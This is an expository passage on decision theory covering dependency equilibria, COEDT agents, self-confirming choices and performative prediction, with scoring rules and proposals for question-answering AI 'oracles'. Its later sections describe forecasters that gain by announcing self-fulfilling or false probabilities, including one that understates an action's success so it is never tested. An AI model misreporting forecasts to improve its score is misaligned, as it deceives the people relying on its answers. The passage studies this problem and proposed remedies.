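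Taylor also asks whether the method can be combined with logical uncertainty, which an agent has when it hasn't yet worked out everything that follows from what it knows. A conditional oracle leaves no room for this because it answers every query immediately, and a commenter on the post is sceptical of any decision theory that starts from a black box. Another of Taylor's questions is whether a version of *Troll Bridge* defeats COEDT. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that conditional expectations are the right way to value actions, because an agent that uses any others will accept a set of bets that loses whatever happens. It still counts the troll as a real problem for EDT.

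## Several evidential agents: dependency equilibria

In Taylor's chain, an association between two programs' unlikely errors was enough to keep them from the best payoff. Such associations matter more between players with different interests, because each player's action can then be evidence about what an opponent will do. Spohn, who argued that deliberating agents have no probabilities for their own acts, had already devised an equilibrium concept for players who treat their actions as such evidence. He thought of it in 1982 and dismissed it as nonsense, but returned to it because he found it disconcerting that perfectly rational players could never cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even over a long but finite series of rounds.

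### Treating one's own action as evidence

Suppose Ann chooses an action a and Bob an action b. Let p(a, b) be the probability of this pair, and let u(a, b) be Ann's payoff. Under EDT, the value of a to Ann is

V(a) = Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b)

where the sum runs over Bob's actions. The distribution p may make the two choices depend on each other. Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, reads p as a description of what the players believe about each other, not as a plan to randomise.

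By his original definition, p is a dependency equilibrium if every action with positive probability has the highest conditional value:

V(a) ≥ V(a′) for every a with p(a) > 0 and every alternative a′

The same must hold for Bob. Written out in full, this condition looks very similar to those for a Nash equilibrium and for a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974:

Nash (with a and b independent): Σ p(b) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b) × u(a′, b)

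Correlated: Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a) × u(a′, b)

Dependency: Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) × u(a′, b)

The conditions for correlated and dependency equilibria differ only in the probabilities Ann uses to evaluate an alternative a′ to her action a. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator has told her to do a, and she evaluates a′ using the probabilities of Bob's actions conditional on a, since switching to a′ wouldn't change what he does. In a dependency equilibrium, she uses the probabilities conditional on a′, because she treats a′ as evidence about what Bob will do. If their choices are independent, both conditions reduce to the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

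The example of the two friends who have to meet at a café shows how much the prime matters. Their public coin gives a correlated equilibrium but not a dependency equilibrium. Given that one friend goes to the good café, the other is there too and the payoff is 1, so going to the bad café, where the payoff is 0.5, isn't the best choice. Now suppose the friends always go to different cafés. Each café is then worth 0 to both of them, so this is a dependency equilibrium but not a correlated one.

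Spohn noticed a flaw in his definition. If p(a′) is zero, V(a′) is 0/0, the same undefined ratio as in the 5-and-10 problem. He considered infinitesimal probabilities, which he thought cumbersome, and Popper functions, which he preferred. He settled on limits because game theorists were used to them. The official definition, which Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, repeats, requires a sequence p₁, p₂, … of fully mixed distributions that converges to p. Writing Vᵣ for conditional values under pᵣ, the condition is

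lim Vᵣ(a) ≥ lim Vᵣ(a′) for every a with p(a) > 0 and every alternative a′

and the same for Bob, with the same sequence.

### Two ways to approach mutual cooperation

Spohn's Prisoner's Dilemma has the following payoffs, with Ann's first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting pays each player 1 more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium.

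Now suppose both players are certain to cooperate. Cooperating is worth 2, but defecting has probability zero, so its value depends on which nearby distributions we choose. Here are two choices, where ε is a small positive number.

| | Errors mostly towards mutual defection | Errors mostly towards one-sided defection |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 − ε − 2ε² | 1 − 2ε − ε² |
| Only Ann defects | ε² | ε |
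| Only Bob defects | ε² | ε |
| Both defect | ε | ε² |
| Limiting value of cooperating | 2 | 2 |
| Limiting value of defecting | 1 | 3 |

Both sequences converge to certain cooperation, but only the sequence with errors towards mutual defection satisfies the definition. At ε = 0.01, defecting has a value of about 1.02 under that sequence and about 2.98 under the other.

In general, let r be the limiting probability that the other player cooperates given that a player defects. Defecting is then worth 3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r. The sequence supports cooperation exactly when r is at most one half for both players.

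Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium because the definition requires only one suitable sequence. Requiring every sequence to work would be too strict, because it would also exclude mutual defection. If a sequence approaches certain mutual defection with nearly all the remaining probability on mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth about 2 and defecting only about 1.

No sequence supports one-sided defection, because the player who cooperates gets 0, while defecting yields at least 1 whatever the other player does.

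In a game with two players and two actions each, a pure outcome (one pair of actions has probability 1) is a dependency equilibrium exactly when each player gets at least the lowest payoff that their other action could bring. The test works because the nearby distributions can always attach the worst case to each unused action. It is the earlier criterion for a self-confirming choice, with the lowest possible payoff as the lowest value the procedure may assign. With more actions, the worst case for one player may conflict with the worst case for the other.

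A weaker bound holds in every game. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove that no player in a dependency equilibrium can expect less than their security level, the highest payoff they can guarantee with a fixed action. They know of no necessary and sufficient condition for a pure outcome to be such an equilibrium.

### Equilibria in which the players sometimes do each action

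When every action has positive probability, no limits are needed, but the equilibria are still unfamiliar. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let c be the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann does, and let d be the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. Cooperating is worth 2c to Ann and defecting is worth 1 + 2d. If she sometimes does each, the two must be equal, so

c − d = 1/2

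Each player's cooperation must therefore be strong evidence of the other's. Spohn finds two families of solutions. In the symmetric family, each player cooperates with the same probability x and has an expected payoff of 1 + x. At x = 1/2, for example, both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates has probability 1/8. The family runs from mutual defection at x = 0 to mutual cooperation at x = 1.

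The asymmetric family favours one player. At one end, Ann cooperates a third of the time and Bob two thirds. Ann's expected payoff is then 2 and Bob's is 1. Bob can't do worse because 1 is his security level.

In Matching Pennies, the only Nash equilibrium, which is also the only correlated equilibrium, gives all four outcomes equal probability. In Spohn's dependency equilibria, each player still shows heads half the time, but the pennies can match with any probability from 0 to 1. If the pennies always match, the second player always loses, but has no reason to prefer heads or tails because they expect to lose whichever side they show.

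This is an odd belief for the second player. Someone who tossed a private coin and thought the opponent couldn't foresee the result would expect to win half the time. The equilibrium rules out this expectation because it includes the assumption that the opponent's choice will match whatever the coin shows.

Bach or Stravinsky is a coordination game in which the players disagree about the better meeting place. If both go to the Bach concert, Ann gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If both go to the Stravinsky concert, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 2. If they miss each other, they get nothing. The two ways of meeting are Nash equilibria and also dependency equilibria. There is also a family in which Ann goes to Bach two thirds of the time and Bob one third:

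| | Bob at Bach | Bob at Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ann at Bach | x | 2/3 − x |
| Ann at Stravinsky | 1/3 − x | x |

Here x can be anything from 0 to 1/3, and each player expects 3x from either concert. The mixed Nash equilibrium has x = 2/9, so each player expects 2/3. At x = 1/3 both expect 1, and at x = 0 they always go to different concerts. Spohn's list is incomplete. Every distribution in which they always go to different concerts is a dependency equilibrium, including certainty that Ann is at Bach and Bob at Stravinsky, because both concerts are then worth nothing to both players.

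Hawk and Dove shows that dependency equilibria can be better for both players than anything a mediator could arrange. Two doves get 6 each, a hawk facing a dove gets 7 and leaves the dove 2, and two hawks get nothing. The highest payoff that both players can expect equally is:

| Type of equilibrium | Highest equal payoff |
|---|---|
| Nash | 14/3 ≈ 4.67 |
| Correlated | 21/4 = 5.25 |
| Dependency | 6 |

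Mutual dove is the dependency equilibrium with a payoff of 6. A mediator can't recommend it, because a player who is told to play dove and is certain that the other will play dove would gain by switching to hawk.

### Any improvement on a Nash equilibrium qualifies

Spohn proves that a pure outcome is a dependency equilibrium whenever both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Let the outcome be (a, b), and let q be the Nash equilibrium, in which Ann and Bob choose independently. The nearby distributions mix the two:

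pᵣ = (1 − 1/r) × certainty of (a, b) + (1/r) × q

1. As r grows, Ann's value for a approaches u(a, b), because when she does a Bob almost always does b.
2. If Ann does some other action a′, the outcome must have come from q. Bob then plays his Nash strategy, whatever a′ is.
3. Against that strategy, a′ is worth at most Ann's Nash payoff, since q is an equilibrium.
4. Her Nash payoff is at most u(a, b) by assumption, so a′ is no better than a.

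The same argument applies to Bob. If q assigns some actions probability zero, we first give them small positive probabilities, chosen so that the opponent still plays the Nash strategy conditional on each of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, q is mutual defection, and the construction gives the errors that supported cooperation above.

Spohn and colleagues extend this result to any number of players and allow any dependency equilibrium in place of the Nash equilibrium. In their proof, which uses the lexicographic lists introduced earlier, they put certainty of the new outcome at the top of the list. Below it, as a fallback, they put the old equilibrium with the new outcome removed. A player who departs from the new outcome therefore expects what the old equilibrium would bring.

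They take the theorem to show that individual rationality can always reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. But the theorem also admits poor outcomes if the fallback is poor enough. In the café game, always missing each other is a dependency equilibrium worth nothing, so every pure outcome is at least as good and is also a dependency equilibrium. Both friends may go to the good café, both to the bad one, or each to a different one. The theorem guarantees that good outcomes are available but gives the players no reason to expect them.

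*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies the idea to agents who can never interact. A large enough universe may contain distant civilisations whose members reason much as people on Earth do but have different values. If one agent's decision to help the others is evidence that they will help in return, all of them may expect to gain. Treutlein models this as a Bayesian game, in which each player has private information about their own values and options.

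In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response given what that player knows. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player, this equilibrium is trivial, because everyone just pursues their own values. Treutlein proves that any outcome that makes some players better off than in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and none worse off, is a dependency equilibrium. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem, meaning that many outcomes better than some benchmark are equilibria. To decide which improvement to expect, Treutlein uses bargaining theory. The folk theorem implies that the Nash bargaining solution, with the Bayesian Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, is a dependency equilibrium.

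Treutlein also shows that a dependency equilibrium with independent actions is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Independence has to hold in the nearby distributions too, because when both players are certain to cooperate, their choices are trivially independent, but mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium.

### What changes if mistakes are independent

Long before Spohn, game theorists used sequences of fully mixed distributions to discard some of the Nash equilibria. Spohn's limits instead add equilibria that Nash's definition excludes.

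Reinhard Selten proposed trembling-hand perfection in 1975. He imagined that every player has a small chance of choosing each action by mistake, independently of the other players' mistakes. A Nash equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some sequence of mistake probabilities that shrinks to zero, each player's equilibrium strategy is a best response at every step to the others' strategies with those mistakes included.

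Suppose the bad café has closed, so meeting there is worth nothing, while meeting at the good one is still worth 1. Both friends going to the closed café is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by going to the good one alone. But if each has any chance of going to the good café by mistake, going there has a positive value for the other. Selten's condition therefore excludes this equilibrium.

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson published sequential equilibrium, which they designed for games in which players move in order. A player may reach a point in the game that had probability zero, and then needs beliefs about how the game got there. Kreps and Wilson derive those beliefs from a sequence of plans in which players make independent mistakes with probabilities that shrink to zero. Each player's plan must be optimal from every point onward, given the limiting beliefs, but the plans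 in the sequence need not be optimal. In a game with simultaneous moves, this allows every Nash equilibrium, including the one at the closed café.

Their condition helps rule out threats that nobody would carry out. In the Ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of 4 dollars, and if the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the only possible divisions are 3 to 1 in the proposer's favour and 2 each. If the responder planned to reject the uneven division and the proposer believed this, the proposer would offer the even one. But a responder who faces the uneven offer gets 1 dollar by accepting and nothing by rejecting. Sequential equilibrium therefore requires the responder to accept, so the proposer offers the uneven division.

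Spohn and colleagues count the even division as a dependency equilibrium. The proposer makes an even offer if the probability of rejection given the uneven offer is at least one third, because the uneven offer is then worth at most 2. They see this as a strength of the concept, since people in experiments often offer something close to an even split. However, rejecting an offer leaves the responder worse off, as with the irrational threats in Taylor's chain. Their version also treats the choices as simultaneous, although the responder sees the offer before choosing. They leave open how to define dependency equilibria when players move in order.

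Independent mistakes would rule out mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, just as they ruled out the bad equilibrium in Taylor's chain. If Ann defects by mistake and Bob's choice is independent of hers, Bob still almost certainly cooperates, so r approaches 1 and the value of defecting approaches 3.

### Games between COEDT agents

Like Spohn's definition, COEDT allows correlated errors, but it has a stricter optimality requirement along the sequence. The oracle has to compare the actions correctly under each nearby distribution, and its answers have to converge to the equilibrium. In the closed café example, the good café has positive value under every fully mixed distribution and the closed one has value zero, so the oracle must always send both friends to the good café. Spohn's definition allows both friends to go to the closed café because it compares only the limits, which can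 both be zero. Spohn and colleagues mention that one might want to exclude ties that appear only in the limit, but don't pursue the idea.

| Concept | Errors by different players | What has to be optimal | Both at the closed café | Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trembling-hand perfection | Independent | Equilibrium strategies, at every step of the sequence | Excluded | Excluded |
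| Sequential equilibrium | Independent | Every plan from every point in the game, in the limit | Allowed | Excluded |
| Dependency equilibrium | May be correlated | Actions with positive probability, in the limit | Allowed | Allowed |
| COEDT | May be correlated | The oracle's answers, at every step of the sequence | Excluded | Allowed |

Since all COEDT agents in a game use the same table of answers, the result of their play is a joint distribution over actions, which may be correlated. If every combination of actions has positive probability, there is a complete description of the equilibria. A fully mixed distribution can come from a reflective conditional oracle exactly when each player is indifferent among all their actions:

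E(uᵢ | a) = E(uᵢ | a′) for every player i and all of that player's actions a and a′

To prove that indifference is sufficient, we start with a distribution over tables that produces the desired mix of actions and correctly answers every query that no player makes. We then add small errors to those unused answers, independently of the players' actions. This makes the distribution over tables fully mixed without changing anyone's behaviour. Every query that a player does make is still an exact tie, so the oracle may keep answering it with the same probabilities. As the errors shrink to zero, the resulting distributions converge to the original one.

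Indifference is also necessary. If some player's actions differ in conditional value, at least one program in that player's chain of two-way choices compares two unequal values. The oracle must answer that comparison the same way every time, so some action never occurs, and the distribution isn't fully mixed.

Fully mixed dependency equilibria satisfy the same condition, so the two concepts can differ only when some combination of actions has probability zero. Those cases are harder to describe because we have to check which values the unused actions can approach.

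Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both possible when COEDT agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents predict each other correctly in both cases, but nothing in the construction makes them choose the better outcome.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose swerving is worth 4 whatever the other driver does, and going straight is worth 5 if the other driver swerves and 0 if they crash. A driver is indifferent between the two actions if the other driver swerves with probability 0.8 given that this driver goes straight. When both drivers are indifferent, there is a line of equilibria in which they are equally likely to go straight and each has an expected payoff of 4. Two separate equilibria lie on the boundary, where one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight.

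The drivers could do slightly better if each independently went straight 10% of the time. They would each expect

0.81 × 4 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 0 = 4.05

This is the best they can do if both choose independently with the same probability, but it isn't an equilibrium, because going straight is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to each driver, more than swerving. A COEDT agent conditions on the action it takes, not on the probability with which it takes that action, so it can't treat its own low probability of going straight as evidence that the other driver's is also low.

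In the Stag Hunt, a hunter can catch a hare alone, for a payoff of 1, or try for a stag, which is worth 2 to each hunter if both try and nothing to a hunter who tries alone. In every fully mixed equilibrium, a hunter who tries for the stag expects the other to join in half the time, so each hunter's expected payoff is 1, the same as for catching a hare. The equilibrium in which both always hunt the stag is separate from these and gives each hunter 2.

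### The geometry of the equilibria

Spohn found that calculating dependency equilibria leads to quadratic equations even in the smallest games. Portakal and Sturmfels took this as an invitation to use algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations describe. Their *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) introduces the Spohn variety, the set of solutions to the equations that make each player indifferent. To avoid division, they multiply out the conditional probabilities:

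p(a′) × Σ p(a, b) × u(a, b) = p(a) × Σ p(a′, b) × u(a′, b)

The fully mixed Nash equilibria are the solutions in which every joint probability is the product of the players' separate probabilities.

A typical game has only finitely many Nash equilibria, but dependency equilibria allow the players' actions to be correlated and can form a continuum. In a typical game with two players and two actions each, the four joint probabilities have three degrees of freedom, and the two indifference equations leave a curve. With three players and two actions each, there are seven degrees of freedom and three equations, so any fully mixed equilibria usually form a four-dimensional set.

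At the boundary, however, multiplying out loses information, as it did when an oracle compared products instead of ratios. If a′ has probability zero, both sides of the equation are zero whatever a′ is worth. Every pure outcome therefore lies on the Spohn variety, including those no rational player would accept.

Portakal and Windisch (2024) study these boundary cases in *Dependency Equilibria*. They begin with a version of Spohn's definition that also requires all of a player's actions to have equal limiting values. This excludes some ordinary Nash equilibria. When both players in Bach or Stravinsky go to the Bach concert, Ann gets 2, but the Stravinsky concert can never be worth more than 1 to her, so the values can't be equal. They say that this version agrees with Spohn's for generic games, but the values in this example would still be unequal after a small change to the payoffs.

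To bring such equilibria back, they allow the nearby points to have coordinates that are negative or even complex numbers. They then prove that every Nash equilibrium lies on the Spohn variety and that, for generic games, every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium in their sense. But for generic games every pure outcome is one too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this includes the outcome in which Ann cooperates and Bob defects. Ann gets 0 there, and the value of her defecting can be made to equal 0 by giving weight w to Bob's cooperating and −3w to his defecting:

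(3 × w − 1 × 3w) / (w − 3w) = 0

No belief corresponds to a weight of −3w. Their definition is convenient for geometry, but only Spohn's describes what a player could rationally believe. Another of their results, which agrees better with Spohn's definition, is a test based on the derivatives of the equations. Passing it is sufficient for genuine fully mixed equilibria to exist arbitrarily close to a pure outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection pass this test and the one-sided outcomes fail it.

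### Are dependency equilibria causal nonsense?

If Bob sees Ann's choice before making his own, his choice can depend on hers. In a dependency equilibrium, Ann's choice also depends on Bob's, which seems to require each choice to cause the other. Spohn originally dismissed the idea for this reason.

Spohn later replied that two choices can be correlated without a causal link between them. By Hans Reichenbach's principle, the correlation can also come from a common cause. Spohn proves that removing a common cause from a causal model can make one of that cause's effects look like a direct cause of another. Decision theory usually leaves out one important cause, the agent's state of mind when choosing, which Spohn calls the decision situation. His "reflexive" models include it. In Newcomb's problem, the decision situation may cause both the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast. In the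 Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players' decision situations may share causes or influence each other before either player acts.

Supporters of CDT can object that an action is an intervention. When Ann considers defecting, she cuts the link between her action and whatever would normally cause it, so from her point of view her action can't share a cause with Bob's. Spohn and colleagues answer that the players' beliefs and desires have had plenty of time to affect each other. The prisoners in the story that gives the game its name are partners in crime with a long history, and they can keep their beliefs about each other when the police put them in separate cells.

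This answers the objection that dependency equilibria require a causal loop, but it doesn't show that Ann should be guided by the correlation. By the time she chooses, Bob's state of mind is already fixed, and defecting gives her a payoff 1 higher in either case. EDT and CDT have the same disagreement over Newcomb's problem, where both sides accept a common cause as part of the problem's description.

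Some philosophers had defended cooperation more directly, by arguing that two rational players in identical situations must act alike. They will then either both cooperate or both defect, and both cooperating is better. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but considers the argument too quick, because it doesn't rule out that both will defect and it fails if the players' situations differ. Dependency equilibria, by contrast, also apply to asymmetric games.

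Spohn and colleagues also describe how players might come to hold such beliefs. If the players have the same conditional beliefs, and each knows the others' beliefs and knows that the others maximise conditional expected utility, those beliefs form a dependency equilibrium. They admit that the proof is trivial, as it is for Nash equilibria, because the result follows almost directly from the assumption that the players already agree. They also adapt Skyrms's deliberational dynamics to players with correlated beliefs. If the process converges, it reaches a dependency equilibrium, but it may not converge, and the standard versions may gradually remove the correlation. They therefore suggest that players record which combinations of actions occur, not only how often each player takes each action.

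Such a record could support an equilibrium in which the players sometimes defect, because it would show what each player does when the other defects. It can't do the same for an equilibrium in which both players are certain to cooperate, because a record with no defections contains no evidence about what Bob does when Ann defects, so r could be anything from 0 to 1.

The common cause has to determine r, the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann defects, and it does so only if it also explains the defections that never happen. If Ann would defect only because of a change in outlook that Bob would probably share, r is low and cooperation is an equilibrium. If she would defect because of a private slip or a change of mind that Bob knows nothing about, r is close to 1 and cooperation is not an equilibrium. Spohn writes that the players are free to break the entanglement, in which case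 they defect. But if Ann can break it on her own, Bob may still cooperate, and she would then get 3 by defecting.

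## Multiple self-confirming choices when every conditional is defined

Mutual cooperation depends on what the players believe about defections that never happen. Other choices are self-confirming even when every conditional is defined. Both friends going to the bad café was one example, and a single agent facing a predictor can likewise settle on a worse choice while valuing every action correctly.

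### A predictor that forecasts the likelier action

Suppose that an agent chooses between actions A and B. A predictor knows the agent's probabilities and forecasts whichever action is more likely. If the two are equally likely, it may forecast either, possibly at random. The agent gets 1 for A and 0.5 for B if the forecast matches the action, and nothing otherwise.

Let x be the probability that the agent takes A, and q the probability that the predictor forecasts A. The predictor looks only at x, so the forecast is A with probability q whichever action the agent ends up taking:

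value of A = q × 1

value of B = (1 − q) × 0.5

A is therefore better exactly when q is above 1/3.

| Probability x of taking A | Forecast | Value of A | Value of B | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | B | 0 | 0.5 | No, x should be 0 |
| 1/2 | A with probability q | q | 0.5 × (1 − q) | Only if q = 1/3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | A | 1 | 0 | No, x should be 1 |
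| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | Yes |

There are three fixed points. In the first, the agent always takes A and gets 1. In the second, it always takes B and gets 0.5. In the third, it takes each action half the time while the predictor forecasts A with probability 1/3. Both actions are then worth 1/3, so the agent is willing to randomise.

The ratio formula still gives 0/0 for A when x is exactly 0, but the value of A is 0 at every positive x below 1/2, so its limit as x approaches 0 is also 0. The agent that always takes B therefore correctly believes that A would yield nothing. Exploration doesn't change its choice. With the earlier exploration rate of 0.01, an agent that usually takes B has x = 0.005. The predictor still forecasts B, and the ordinary ratio formula gives A a value of 0, so the agent keeps favoring B. Its average payoff is 0.4975, compared with 0.995 for an agent that usually takes A.

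To remove the worse fixed point, exploration would have to push x up to one half. Predictor errors would have to be similarly large. If the predictor announces the wrong forecast with probability d, an agent that always takes B values A at d and B at 0.5 × (1 − d), so B stays better until d reaches 1/3. The mixed point is much less stable. If x rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the predictor forecasts A for certain, A becomes worth 1, and the agent switches to always taking A.

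EDT and CDT agree throughout this example because the forecast depends on the agent's probabilities and not on the act. The agent learns nothing more about the forecast from learning which action it has taken, so P(forecast | A) and P(forecast | do(A)) are equal. Suppose instead that the predictor ran the agent's program and always got the same answer as the agent. Under EDT, A would then be worth 1 and B 0.5 at every x strictly between 0 and 1. A rule based on limits would leave only the fixed point at A, while CDT would still have three fixed points.

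The example becomes a game if we treat the predictor as a second player who earns 1 for a correct forecast. The three fixed points are then the game's three Nash equilibria. By the theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues, each equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it, including the one in which the agent always gets half the payoff it could have had.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

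Beliefs about one's own choice are a special case of a forecast that affects what it is about. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers withdraw their money or leave it according to what they read. If the newspaper announces p, the actual probability becomes

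f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

An announcement is accurate when f(p) = p, which happens at p = 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The function f is defined at every p, so no division by zero occurs.

The pattern resembles that of the three choices. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly replaces its announced probability with the one that the announcement produced. If it starts at 0.5, the next figure is 0.476, and the sequence falls to 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, the next figure is 0.718, and the sequence climbs to 0.9. Only an announcement of exactly 0.6 stays at 0.6.

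A forecaster can also be more accurate at some fixed points than at others. Suppose that a forecaster announces a number x, and that near −2 the outcome averages 2x + 2, so announcing −2 is self-confirming. Suppose that 4 is also self-confirming, and that announcing a number slightly off 4 moves the average about five sixths as far from 4 in the opposite direction. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 when the forecaster announces −2 and of 4 when it announces 4, the expected squared errors are 1 and 16. A forecaster that learns from past outcomes and ignores its own influence drifts away from −2, because announcing −1.9 produces an average of −1.8. Near 4 its errors shrink, so it settles there if it starts close enough, even though its forecasts would be more accurate at −2.

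A forecaster that did take its influence into account might prefer −2 for its accuracy, which worries people who want AI systems that only answer questions. Such systems are also called oracles, though they have no special power to resolve self-reference. In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi and Johannes consider a trusted system that predicts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, and if it predicts a fall, they sell and prices fall. People could ask it to choose the prediction that is better for humanity, but they wanted a system that only predicts so that they wouldn't have to give it the right goals.

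### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. It is strictly proper if, for events the forecast can't influence, the forecaster maximises its expected score only by announcing its true belief. The quadratic rule is an example. For an announcement p followed by an actual probability f, the expected score is

2 × (p × f + (1 − p)(1 − f)) − p² − (1 − p)²

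Applied to the bank run, it gives:

| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

Among the accurate announcements, the two that leave the least doubt about the outcome score highest. But the forecaster gets the highest score of all by declaring a run certain, which is false because the declaration only makes a run very likely.

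Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that strictly proper rules can reward this kind of manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on a randomly drawn f, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point strictly inside the range of possible forecasts. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, they can design a rule whose best report is arbitrarily close to accurate. This rule penalises mistakes at some probabilities far more heavily than the same mistakes at others, and it always favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate reports.

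*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring the gap between a forecast and the probabilities it produces, which one can estimate from repeated observations. In the bank example, the gap is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The forecaster then has no reason to lie or to prefer one of the three, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

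Their other proposal is to forecast outcomes conditional on what people do in response to the forecast. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. No single probability is correct. But a pair of conditional forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it, is correct whatever the officials read, provided the forecast affects cases only through the decision to impose distancing.

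Conditioning removes the loop but brings back the undefined conditionals. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt, a first action succeeds with probability 0.5 and a second with probability 0.25. A decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast, and the forecaster receives a penalty equal to the squared error of its forecast for that action. Honest forecasts lead to the first action and an expected penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first action succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The decision-maker never takes the first action, so nobody discovers that its forecast was false. The decision-maker is stuck like the agent that takes the 5, and here the forecaster gains by keeping it stuck. One remedy is to give the forecaster the same reward as the decision-maker, so that it gains by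 steering towards the better action.

### Avoiding the choice

A forecaster could also predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) proposes occasionally erasing the forecast before anyone reads it and training the system to predict the outcome on those occasions. The correct forecast then no longer depends on what the system forecasts. Armstrong adds that self-confirming predictions are hard to find in advance without a good understanding of the world.

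The drawback is that the answer describes a situation the reader isn't in. If a run would have probability 0.3 with no forecast, the system outputs 0.3, and readers who act on that figure bring the probability down to 0.246. Rubi and Johannes point out that the loop can also return through a second system. If two companies each have an oracle of this kind, each oracle's calculation leaves out its own influence but includes the effect of people reading the other's answer, and the two answers are consistent with each other only at a fixed point.

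Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, would still let an oracle's answer influence the outcome, but would have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. For example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Any of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would become correct if the oracle announced it. By picking one, the oracle would be making a decision about her company that her question gave it no grounds for.

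The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result when a reader narrows it down and acts on any part of it. A weaker test, which requires only that the reaction to the whole set fall inside it, would make both {0.1} and {0.9} minimal answers, so the oracle would again have to pick one. Under the stricter test there is always a smallest set. One can build it by starting with the reaction to no answer at all and repeatedly adding the reactions to every part of the set built so far, including limits where necessary.

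If the oracle may report only intervals, and under a further assumption about how readers react, its answer is the interval between the probability with no forecast and the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. For the bank, a no-forecast probability of 0.3 gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, and one of 0.7 gives the interval from 0.7 to 0.9. The oracle chooses nothing, but the reader learns about only one of the stable outcomes. Heitzig has a variant that includes every self-confirming value but gives a less precise answer.

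An adviser can report a set of fixed points, but the agent facing the predictor has to take A or B, so it needs a rule for selecting one of them.

### Rules for selecting a fixed point

The obvious rule is to compare the fixed points in advance and take the best, which here is always taking A. Updateless decision theory recommends something close to this when it has an agent choose a whole policy before it acts. But the best policy need not be a fixed point. Change Newcomb's problem so that the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the agent is more likely than not to take one box, and let x now be the probability of taking one box. For x above one half, the average payoff is

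1,000,000 + 1,000 × (1 − x)

The agent does best by keeping x, its probability of taking one box, just above one half. At x = 0.51, it averages $1,000,490. But at the moment of choice, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more under both EDT and CDT, because the forecast depends only on x. Once we define the missing values by limits, the only fixed point is to take both boxes every time, which yields $1,000. An agent that compares only fixed points must therefore choose that policy. It could get the million by comparing all policies instead, but it would then have to take one box about half the time despite valuing both boxes more.

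With several agents, we need a standard for which outcome is "best". An outcome is Pareto-best if no other would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This standard selects the good café for the two friends, but it doesn't rank the Bach and Stravinsky concerts, because Ann prefers one and Bob the other. Spohn's result that Pareto-best outcomes are always available as dependency equilibria doesn't rank the two concerts either.

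John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten offered a more complete theory in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Two of their criteria are payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that every player prefers, and risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

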